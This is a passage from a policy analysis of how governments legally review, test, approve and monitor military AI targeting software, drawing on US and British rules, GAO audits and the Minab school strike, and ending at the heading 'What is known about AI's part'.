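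Commanders don't have to test software themselves. Sari and Evans accept that commanders can rely on developers, testers and reviewers, so a careful legal review makes it more reasonable to trust a system. But the review doesn't excuse a commander who ignores a report from the morning of a strike that families have moved in next to the target.

### Whether the duty covers decision support

The ordinary version of Roadwatch does not fire anything, so it is not a weapon. Buchan would still review it as a "means" of warfare, which he defines as equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability without being a weapon itself. Under this definition, Israel's Lavender, Gospel (which recommends buildings as targets) and Where's Daddy? (which tracks people to their homes) all need a review, even though people make the final decisions. Software for mapping terrain or navigating an aircraft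 would not count as a means of warfare.

Sari and Evans define the terms more narrowly. A means of attack is a weapon together with the equipment it needs to work, and a method is how a force carries out an attack, such as aerial bombardment. By these definitions, software that informs a commander's decision is neither. It would become a method only if no decision came between the software nominating a target and other units attacking it.

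The narrow reading could reward the wrong behaviour, because a force could take its software outside the duty by adding an officer who approves each nomination in 20 seconds. Buchan's reading has a less serious problem. Its boundary is hard to draw, since a digital map that marks schools also affects which buildings a force attacks. His reading still fits the purpose of Article 36 better, because a wrong nomination can kill the same people as a faulty missile sensor.

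According to Buchan, the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so a system like Maven could escape review unless lawyers treated it as part of a weapon system. A defence ministry can decide as a matter of policy to review all software that nominates targets, without first settling whether that software counts as a weapon or part of a weapon system.

A legal review could still miss the main danger. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass one. In their view, the problem lies less in the systems' design than in how the army used them to produce so many targets so quickly. A reviewer should therefore treat the pace of work as part of the expected use, and could approve a system on the condition that each analyst's workload is capped.

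### Systems that differ from the one reviewed

Buchan argues that an existing system counts as new, and needs another review, when it undergoes a material change. Software that defends a state's own networks needs another review if engineers modify it to attack an enemy's networks, but a drone made lighter to save fuel does not. A change in the state's legal obligations also calls for a new review.

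A change in how software is used can matter as much to a legal review as a change in its code. Assaad and Dorsey give the example of Project Maven, where operators repurposed video-analysis software for targeting. Approval for video analysis would not have covered its use in targeting.

Gradual retraining is harder to judge. Suppose Roadwatch's developer updates it every week, and each update changes its answers on 1 per cent of a fixed set of videos. No single update looks material, but after 20 weeks up to 20 per cent of the answers could differ from those of the version the lawyers reviewed. Engineers should compare each update with the reviewed version as well as with last week's.

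Sometimes people discover a defect in a system that has not changed. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper from the Asser Institute, gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a local clothing pattern confuses the software when seen from a particular angle. In the second, officers under pressure consult a language model about targets, and because they write as if in a hurry, its answers favour speed over accuracy. Both defects were present when reviewers approved the systems, so most rules that require a new review after a modification would not apply.

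Kwik proposes that approval should always be provisional. Reviewers would keep collecting data after fielding and revise their conclusions. They might bar the drone from regions where people wear such patterns. He thinks they could reasonably withdraw approval of the language model entirely, because a model that responds to urgency may also respond to anger or desperation.

Revising a legal review could take longer than the month in which these deaths occurred, so Kwik also wants units to share reports and commanders to act at once. A platoon commander who learned of the drone's errors could stop using it, or fly it only where surveillance found no local civilians. It would be unreasonable to keep flying it after checking only for distinctive clothing, because the commander would still be guessing that the clothing caused the errors.

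Kwik presents this as good practice, not existing law, because the stages listed in Article 36 end with adoption. He concedes that it would take a lot of staff and money. Buchan rejects the idea that states must review AI continuously. But Belgium's procedure, which Kwik quotes, already requires a new evaluation when relevant information appears after a review. Such a rule would have covered both examples without constant review, provided someone had noticed the errors and told the lawyers.

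The harder objection to provisional approval is that civilians may die before anyone discovers a defect. Such approval is easier to defend if a force starts with a few carefully checked uses than if it immediately applies the system to thousands of targets.

### What the law requires of developers

Article 36 binds only states, so a company that builds targeting software with its own money has no duty under it to review that software. Sari and Evans add that the article doesn't forbid a state from developing or possessing a weapon that it could never lawfully use.

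Other British laws do affect companies. Under the Geneva Conventions Act 1957, anyone who helps commit a grave breach of the conventions, such as knowingly launching a disproportionate attack, can be criminally liable. The government refuses an export licence if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the product for serious violations. When a company acts under the defence ministry's direction or control, the state is responsible for its conduct. But these rules mainly concern how people use or sell a system, and have little influence on its design.

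Sari and Evans argue that the ministry's guidance doesn't fill this gap. In JSP 936, the ministry's main directive on AI, the section on ethics and law has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and the passages on assurance don't mention law. The directive tells developers to obtain their own legal advice. But a company can't decide how Britain interprets the country's obligations, and many small AI firms have no lawyer on staff.

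Counting paragraphs is a crude measure, since a short passage can refer readers to a detailed legal manual, and the ministry is revising its manual to cover AI. The complaint about timing is stronger. In traditional procurement, the first formal legal review happens when the ministry commits money to develop a capability, but a start-up's product may be almost finished by the time the ministry considers it. If the lawyers then find a serious problem, the ministry must pay for a redesign, restrict the product or abandon it. Sari and Evans expect pressure to bend the law instead. They want the ministry to tell companies early what performance each use requires, but the legal team that conducts the reviews has no general mandate to advise industry.

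Assaad and Dorsey, whose paper Perry World House published at the University of Pennsylvania, would also bring law in from the start. They divide a system's life into four stages:

- Plan: identify the legal obligations.
- Design: require that people can question and audit the system's reasoning.
- Develop: test both technical performance and compliance with the law.
- Deploy: train operators in the technology and in their legal responsibility.

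For Roadwatch, this could mean recording the source of every nomination from the first prototype, because adding these records later might require rebuilding the software. Assaad and Dorsey say little about how much evidence is enough at each stage. They also claim that their method will result in lawful systems. That claim is too strong, because they themselves argue that software that passes a review can still contribute to unlawful attacks.

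### Whether existing law is enough

The British government's 2022 AI strategy is more confident. Sari and Evans quote it as calling the law of war a "robust, principle-based framework" and saying that "nothing about AI fundamentally changes" Britain's obligations. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 2, with five abstentions, to affirm that international law applies throughout the life of military AI systems.

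There is a good case for this view. The rules are deliberately general so that they still apply when technology changes, while a treaty written around today's AI could soon be out of date. Buchan reads the existing text of Article 36 as covering decision support, allowing conditions and requiring a new review after a material change. If most states neglect the duty they already have, giving them more duties may achieve little.

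Sari and Evans agree that the obligations haven't changed, but say the strategy fails to account for uncertainty about how they apply. The principle of distinction doesn't specify what level of confidence software must reach before it nominates a vehicle as a target. Governments could clarify this without a new treaty by publishing how they interpret the rules for particular uses.

Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether a state applies the law properly. The campaign group Article 36 (2016) notes that states need not share their reviews, that no international body checks compliance and that there is no agreed standard for a review. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a full review could reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy. But a ministry could safely publish how many AI systems its lawyers had reviewed, restricted and refused. If it had reviewed 50 and approved them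 all without conditions, legislators would have good reason to ask how thorough the reviews were.

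## How governments approve military AI for use

The United States publishes its rules on who must approve an autonomous weapon, so outsiders can compare them with what the Pentagon does. The main rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. They place strict demands on a small class of weapons but hardly affect software that only recommends targets. In 2026 the Pentagon changed several other rules to field AI faster, while the offices that check the results were short of staff.

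### Which weapons need senior approval

An autonomous weapon system needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Two of them, the under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, are the same at both stages. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

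Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against incoming objects such as missiles, under an operator's supervision;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

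The first exemption depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator can select a single tank or a particular formation of tanks. Choosing a model of tank is not enough, so a weapon that attacks any tank of that model is autonomous.

The armed version of Roadwatch, the invented launcher-finding software, attacks launchers itself, so it needs both approvals. The ordinary version works with unarmed drones and needs neither, because the directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. If a developer built this version into a missile system, finding and prioritising possible targets would count as semi-autonomous functions as long as an operator kept control over selecting them. The system would then have to follow the directive's testing rules but wouldn't need the senior review.

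The directive sets no minimum standard for that control, so a 20-second approval is enough to keep a system out of senior review. The exemption makes sense for a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft. It is harder to defend for software that proposes thousands of targets, because the operator relies on the software to find the targets to choose from.

### What the officials must verify

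Before development, the officials mostly check designs and plans. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. The design must account for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review, and the developer needs a plan for realistic tests that include possible enemy action.

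Before officials approve the weapon for fielding, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, and the developer must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The Department of Defense also requires a demonstration that the interface, training and procedures allow operators to exercise appropriate judgement and obey the law of war. A seeded-error trial would be a good way to show this.

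A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", but doesn't include an error rate. It gives the under secretary for research and engineering the job of overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a published threshold, two panels of officials could both follow the rules, read the same test report and reach opposite decisions.

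The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the whole review for urgent military need if any official who would conduct it asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. Some waiver power is reasonable in a sudden war, but the directive doesn't specify when a waiver expires.

Little is known about how often the review takes place. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense (2023) suggests that either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria or any such weapon had received a waiver. The spokesperson's statement does not cover weapons the Pentagon has developed since 2019.

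### The overdue revision and the unpublished doctrine

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews of the policy. No published revision had been found by early December. The Pentagon may have revised the directive without publishing the new version, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

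That doctrine is unclassified, but the latest edition the public can read is still the 2018 *JP 3-60*. Bloomberg reviewed the new text, and The Straits Times published its report as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

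These passages are a forecast and don't authorise any weapon. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law. But an operator who only watches while AI initiates an attack no longer selects the target. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that worked this way would count as autonomous and would need senior review unless one of the other exemptions covered it. The revision could keep or relax that rule.

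The June memorandum also makes assurance one of its four pillars. The government must ensure that its AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no supplier can materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule on changes would help keep test results current. War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. The memorandum does assign one part of the work. The secretary of war, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods.

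### Thirty days to adopt a new model

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 puts more weight on speed. The strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable AI models available, within 30 days of their release, according to War on the Rocks. It also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that don't come from a statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, not statute, so the board could in principle waive its testing rules.

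Thirty days is long enough for a useful test. Ten investigators who each checked eight target nominations a day would get through 1,760 in 22 working days. If all of the nominations were right, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 0.17 per cent, or fewer than two wrongful nominations in 1,000. But if the model failed and engineers repaired it, the count would start again. Testers would also have to fit security tests and a trial of how well analysts catch the new model's mistakes into the same month.

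In May the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. If each released a new model every three months, testers would have 32 to evaluate each year, or about one every 11 days. War on the Rocks reports that the department relies on benchmarks the suppliers provide and lacks the capacity to evaluate these models independently at the scale it needs.

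A 30-day rule is much easier to defend for office work than for targeting. The Pentagon could let staff summarise documents with a new model after 30 days but keep it out of Maven until analysts had worked with it in a full trial. A single deadline for both uses would either delay the office work or leave too little time for the targeting trial.

Pressure for speed also affects human review. Intelligence officials have publicly set a goal of making 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If one person spent ten minutes reviewing each decision, keeping up would require 167 people working at the same time.

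### Faster reviews of counter-drone weapons

The Pentagon has taken a more careful approach to weapons that stop small drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on them on 28 September 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. It keeps the safety and legal reviews but speeds them up:

- Lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
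- Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Approvers must use relevant test results from other services and agencies.
- When tests point to low or manageable risk, approvers will issue interim or time-limited approvals.

Much of this is sensible. A second safety review of an identical jammer in the same use would add paperwork but little evidence, and a time-limited approval means that someone has to review the system again. Counter-drone weapons are also a fairly good area in which to speed up approval, because their targets are machines.

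The danger is that approvers will reuse test results where conditions differ. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes the rule as using earlier approvals and test data to accelerate "comparable decisions". A gun that passed its tests at an empty desert base might be unsafe at a base beside a motorway, where rounds that miss a drone could land on traffic. Reusing the desert results therefore requires an argument that the two cases are comparable.

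Refusing a weapon has also become harder, because an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. Under a corrected copy of the memorandum, dated 5 November, officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction", according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Recording the harm from delay is reasonable, but if approvals need no similar explanation, officials under pressure will tend to approve. Officials could use the same form to record the expected harm from both approving and refusing.

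### Combat performance as evidence

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth announced on 30 September, is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's target date for initial operations is 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. Some of the powers Hegseth wants for the command may require new legislation.

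The trade publication MeriTalk quotes a letter of 19 October from the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," they wrote. They also promised not to declare systems ready "on paper".

Evidence from combat avoids one weakness of testing, that a test range differs from a war, because the enemy, the weather and the exhausted operators are all real. But its value depends on what units count. Suppose drone A destroys 80 launchers and two civilian lorries, while drone B destroys 95 launchers and 20 civilian lorries. If units report only launchers, drone B wins the larger order. Units are likely to have good figures for launchers, because they were looking for them, but they have to investigate to find out who was in a burnt lorry.

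Combat results also come too late to justify a weapon's first use, though they can support a decision to buy more of it or use it more widely. The competitions and exercises in West and Strasiser's letter could supply some of the evidence needed before first use, provided they include civilians and decoys as well as targets.

Who judges the results also matters. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a single task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with its own authority over operational tests. Under either arrangement, an organisation whose purpose is to field drones could end up judging whether they work. Congress created a separate testing office in 1983, which reports to lawmakers every year on major weapons programmes.

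### Fewer people in the independent testing office

Under Directive 3000.09, that office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons and evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut in its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. By September 2025 it had 45 posts.

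The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the effects in a report of 30 June 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives the main findings. In February 2026 the testing office oversaw just 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that skips some of the usual steps, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand this work. The office's staff warned that the services could use fast tracks to avoid legally required tests.

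The office also dropped about 90 programmes from its full oversight list, some because they had ended or finished testing. Defense News reports that the list fell from 265 programmes to 173. On those figures, the office went from about one authorised post for every two programmes to one for every four. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 173 as the number before the cuts, so it is unclear how many remain. According to both accounts, staff had to take on programmes outside their expertise.

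These figures cover all kinds of weapons, so they don't show how many AI systems went without independent testing. GAO identified a risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but did not confirm that this had happened. Still, AI needs more testing after fielding than most hardware, because suppliers update it so often. One of the two directorates that the reorganisation abolished dealt with emerging technologies.

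### What GAO found in ten AI projects

A second GAO report, *Artificial Intelligence*, from 14 October 2026, covers AI directly. According to the report, the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI in February. GAO surveyed officials on ten projects, including software for recognising targets, processing surveillance data and supporting tactical decisions. A story by the American broadcaster NPR, published by KJZZ as *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes their answers.

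Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. This is partly a good sign, since a team that looks hard for problems usually finds some. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's six tenets of responsible AI, which include calls for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

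The survey gives rare detail about these programmes, but ten projects are too few to represent all 378. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, a result of three in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Some projects were also at an early stage, when a team may not yet have planned its monitoring. The tenets come from a 2021 memo that officials regard as important but that is not binding.

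Part of the explanation is that the team promoting the tenets is small. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February, which left one person for every 126 uses of AI. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A working council where officials could share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing and define the council's role, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

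### Britain's directive

Britain's main directive, JSP 936, applies to defence AI in general, including recommendation software that isn't a weapon. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it applies the ministry's ethical principles. Lawyers review weapons separately.

The British approach has a clear advantage for a system like Roadwatch, because a named officer has to consider the system even though an analyst approves every target. But that officer belongs to the organisation that wants to use the software. The American senior review is further removed from the programme, but Roadwatch would never reach it. A ministry could combine the advantages of both by requiring any software that nominates targets to be reviewed by officials outside the service buying it.

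### What international texts require

International texts cover testing in much less detail than these national rules do. In 2019, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, adopted guiding principles that make risk assessment part of designing, testing and deploying a weapon. A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 calls for rigorous testing of military AI throughout its life. Neither the principles nor the declaration is legally binding, and neither sets an acceptable error rate.

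The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, did not change this. Government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but not on whether it would be binding, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026). The conference gave them two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", wording that emerged after Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

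People disagree about how much this achieved. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in October. Since the experts work by consensus, a single government can block any testing requirement.

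Even a strong treaty might leave out much of the AI that armed forces now use. The talks concern autonomous weapons, so a treaty would probably not cover software like Maven, which the American senior review doesn't cover either.

### The case for speed

In November 2025 Hegseth summed up his approach to procurement: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." There is a serious argument for this. Soldiers may die because a counter-drone gun has not yet been approved, and civilians may die because tired staff are still doing work that software would do more accurately. Investigators can trace the deaths that a bad system causes, but hardly anyone counts the deaths that approving a good system sooner would have prevented.

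Some delays also produce little evidence. War on the Rocks reports that certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months under a procedure designed for systems that rarely change. The supplier may have replaced the model several times by then.

An invented example shows how strong the argument can be. A staff without AI approves two wrongful attacks a day. Officials think there is an 80 per cent chance that new software would cut this to one a day, and a 20 per cent chance that it would raise it to five. A 30-day trial would show which is true. The table gives the expected number of wrongful attacks in a 40-day war:

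| Choice | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|
| Never use the software | 80 |
| Use it from the first day and never check it | 72 |
| Start the trial on the first day, then use the software if it passes | 72 |
| Use it from the first day, and withdraw it after five days if it is worse | 51 |
| Finish the trial before the war, then use the software if it passed | 48 |

In this example, even unchecked software is better than none, and a trial that begins with the war does not reduce the total number of wrongful attacks over 40 days compared with unchecked use. Forty days is a realistic length for a war, close to the 38 days of the campaign against Iran. In a longer war the trial would reduce the total, because after the first month it would prevent an average of 0.6 wrongful attacks a day.

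It is still best to finish the trial before the war, when waiting causes no battlefield deaths. The need for speed is therefore a stronger argument against slow paperwork and leaving tests until a crisis than against testing itself. Testing can also speed up procurement. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that leading companies bring complex products to market quickly by involving testers early and testing repeatedly as the design develops. The Pentagon's policies for fast-track and major programmes largely did not reflect these practices.

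Using the software at once and withdrawing it if it proves worse is tempting for a force already at war, because it comes close to the best result. But this approach exposes civilians to a system that might more than double the number of wrongful attacks. It also works only if the force recognises those attacks within five days, yet the outdated target record behind the Minab strike went uncorrected for years.

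## Monitoring, re-approval and investigation after fielding

A force can withdraw bad software only if it notices the harm. That includes software that passed its tests, because the evidence behind an approval goes out of date. Roadwatch passed its trial on one river plain in spring. By August the crops are taller, the enemy hides vehicles under tarpaulins, half the analysts have gone home and the supplier has updated the vision model. The approval still stands, but nobody has tested Roadwatch with all these changes together.

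Richard and colleagues conclude that approval of an AI agent has to be ongoing, because some of the evidence can only come from use. They want testers to keep monitoring the agent's behaviour after fielding, renew the baseline they compare it with, watch for drift in the agent's goals and field the agent in stages. Where nobody can produce the evidence, they want officials to define when existing evidence expires and who is responsible for it.

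### Keeping an approval current

Re-baselining means measuring a system's normal behaviour again. Suppose analysts disagreed with 3 per cent of an agent's choices when it was approved, and with 6 per cent two months later. Testers need to find out why disagreement rose before they accept 6 per cent as normal. If they reset the baseline automatically each month, they will treat any decline as normal the following month.

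To detect drift in Roadwatch, testers could rerun the same 1,000 stored videos every week. Any change in the answers would show that the software has changed. If the answers stay the same but new videos show many unfamiliar vehicles, conditions in the field have changed. A rise in rejected nominations is harder to interpret, because the software may have become worse or the analysts more careful. A seeded-error trial would help to distinguish between these causes.

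All this depends on records. For each nomination, the system should automatically save:

- the inputs, with their sources and dates;
- the model version and, for an agent, the contents of its memory;
- the recommendation, its rank and its stated confidence;
- what the reviewer saw, how long the review took and what the reviewer decided;
- the outcome of any strike, and who established it.

Each piece of evidence then needs an expiry condition and an owner. For Roadwatch these might be:

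| Evidence | Expires | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Identification trial | On 30 June, or with any new model version | Test centre |
| Analysts' catch rate | When half of the analysts have changed, or the workload passes 200 nominations a day | Brigade training officer |
| Intelligence on a fixed site | After 12 months without a check against new imagery | Intelligence office that keeps the record |

Software can enforce some of these conditions by blocking nominations that rely on expired evidence, but other triggers need a person to act on them. One strike on a school or clinic should pause attacks on similar targets, because the cause may affect many other records. Someone outside the unit should decide when to lift the pause, because the unit will want to resume using its software. Perhaps few programmes are ready for this, since three of the ten project officials in the GAO survey didn't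 know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously.

### How many strikes it takes to notice a change

Suppose 2 per cent of strikes were wrongful when a force approved its software, and the rate has since doubled to 4 per cent. The force wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With p₀ as the old rate and p₁ as the new one, the number of strikes it must examine is approximately

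n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The constants are the normal-curve values for a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. If the rate of wrongful strikes rises from 0.02 to 0.04, n is about 390 strikes. Investigators would expect about eight of these to be wrongful at the old rate and about 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13.

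They must establish the outcome of every one of those strikes independently of the intelligence that justified it. If they can do this for only a random sample, many more wrongful strikes happen before the alarm:

| Share of strikes investigated | Strikes needed for 390 known outcomes | Wrongful strikes by then, at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 390 | 16 |
| One in 10 | 3,900 | 156 |
| One in 100 | 39,000 | 1,560 |

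The campaign against Iran hit about 340 targets a day. At that pace, with one strike per target, 390 strikes would take little more than a day and 3,900 would take 11 days. The number of strikes in the last row is three times the total for the whole 38-day campaign. These figures strongly support staged fielding. A force that starts with ten strikes a day and investigates them all needs 39 days to reach 390, but if 4 per cent of strikes are wrongful, only about 16 wrongful strikes will have occurred by then.

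Investigators can often reach a conclusion sooner by updating the odds after each case. If they start with even odds that the rate of wrongful strikes is 4 rather than 2 per cent, each wrongful strike doubles the odds and each lawful one lowers them by about 2 per cent. If they raise the alarm when the odds reach 16 to 1 and end the review when they fall to about 1 to 5, their error rates are roughly the same as before. When the rate has doubled, they need about 240 strikes on average.

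A force that checked each block of 390 strikes separately could also expect one or two false alarms in a campaign of 13,000 strikes. Suspending useful software each time could harm soldiers and civilians. It would be sensible to slow the pace and check each nomination more thoroughly first, then suspend the software if the next cases confirm the problem.

### How missed harm improves the record

Ordinary damage assessment rarely supplies the outcome data this method needs. It mainly checks whether the weapon hit and destroyed the target, so the strike on the school in Minab counts as a success.

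If investigators recognise only half of all wrongful strikes, a rise in the true rate from 2 to 4 per cent appears as a rise from 1 to 2 per cent, and detecting it takes about 790 investigations instead of 390. If the quality of investigation also changes, the recorded rate can fall while the true rate rises. For example, if the true rate doubles from 2 to 4 per cent but the share recognised falls from 80 to 30 per cent, the recorded rate drops from 1.6 to 1.2 per cent, and the software appears to have improved. This could easily happen in a fast campaign, because the pace that causes more errors also leaves less time to investigate them.

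Missed harm can also affect later versions of the software. If a destroyed school stays labelled as a military building in the archive, developers may train the next model on that label.

A low official count of civilian deaths is weak evidence that few civilians died if the military excludes deaths from some strikes or lacks the infrastructure to receive reports of harm. CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's total for 2025 left out deaths from its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. According to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, when Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to Southern Command, which directs those strikes, the command replied that it had no infrastructure for such reports.

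### The inspector general's findings

According to Just Security, Congress required a policy on civilian harm in 2018, and the Pentagon published an action plan in 2022 after press reports on botched airstrikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The plan contains 133 actions under 11 objectives. In May, the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on how well the department had carried out the plan.

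By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. It had hired specialists, set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and developed a data platform due to start work on 1 October 2025. Then the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed major changes. By the planned finish in September 2025, the department had fully met none of the 11 objectives. The secretary of war had announced no decision on the proposals by April 2026, but parts of the department had already ended funding for the platform, stopped holding steering meetings and lost or reassigned many of the specialists.

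The inspector general warned that the department may therefore fail to comply with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires. The under secretary for policy only partly agreed with the recommendations and disagreed that a plan to ensure compliance was needed.

Some of the problems began before the cuts. Fifteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified staff, and the steering committee didn't assign responsibility for the actions until December 2024. *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress some of the disruption came from reorganisation. But the department had also asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law that requires the centre. A former head of harm assessments there told The Intercept (2026) that the inspector general's report was a "whitewash" that played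 down the damage.

The evaluation was about civilian harm in general rather than AI, but it matters for AI because a force trying to establish the outcomes of 390 strikes would need a platform that collects reports of harm from every command. According to The Intercept, the commander of the Iran war said on the day the report came out that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools.

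*Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has also developed an AI assistant to speed up this work. Truthout also reports that service members now use Maven and another AI tool, AskSage, to assess the civilian surroundings of targets. Such tools could help a small staff cover more sites. But if Maven lists a school as a naval facility, an assessment that draws on the same record may repeat the mistake.

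Criticism over the hundreds of civilians killed since the cuts may lead to a partial restoration of the programme, which senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The most detailed account of the strike is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds on 28 February, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other reports put the total above 170. The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls separated it from the compound by 2017, and a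 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings.

The site was still listed as a military facility when it went into Maven with other possible targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Before the war, Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the site, partly because planners had decided not to involve them. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

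An annual expiry date would have required someone to check the entry about eight times between 2018 and the strike. A date alone would probably not have been enough, since staff reviewed the building several times after an analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The reviewer would also have had to compare the entry with a recent image.

The US government has said little publicly. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that in March Hegseth announced an investigation by a general from outside CENTCOM and promised to share the truth "when we have it". The officials say that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and that the report has been nearly complete for months. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

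CNN reported the same month that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a summary of CNN's report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the review's final phase had not begun. The review seems to be separate from the general's investigation. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to hold back the general's report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the general's report by early December.

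United Nations investigators have gone further than the American officials. In September they found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment.

### What is known about AI's part

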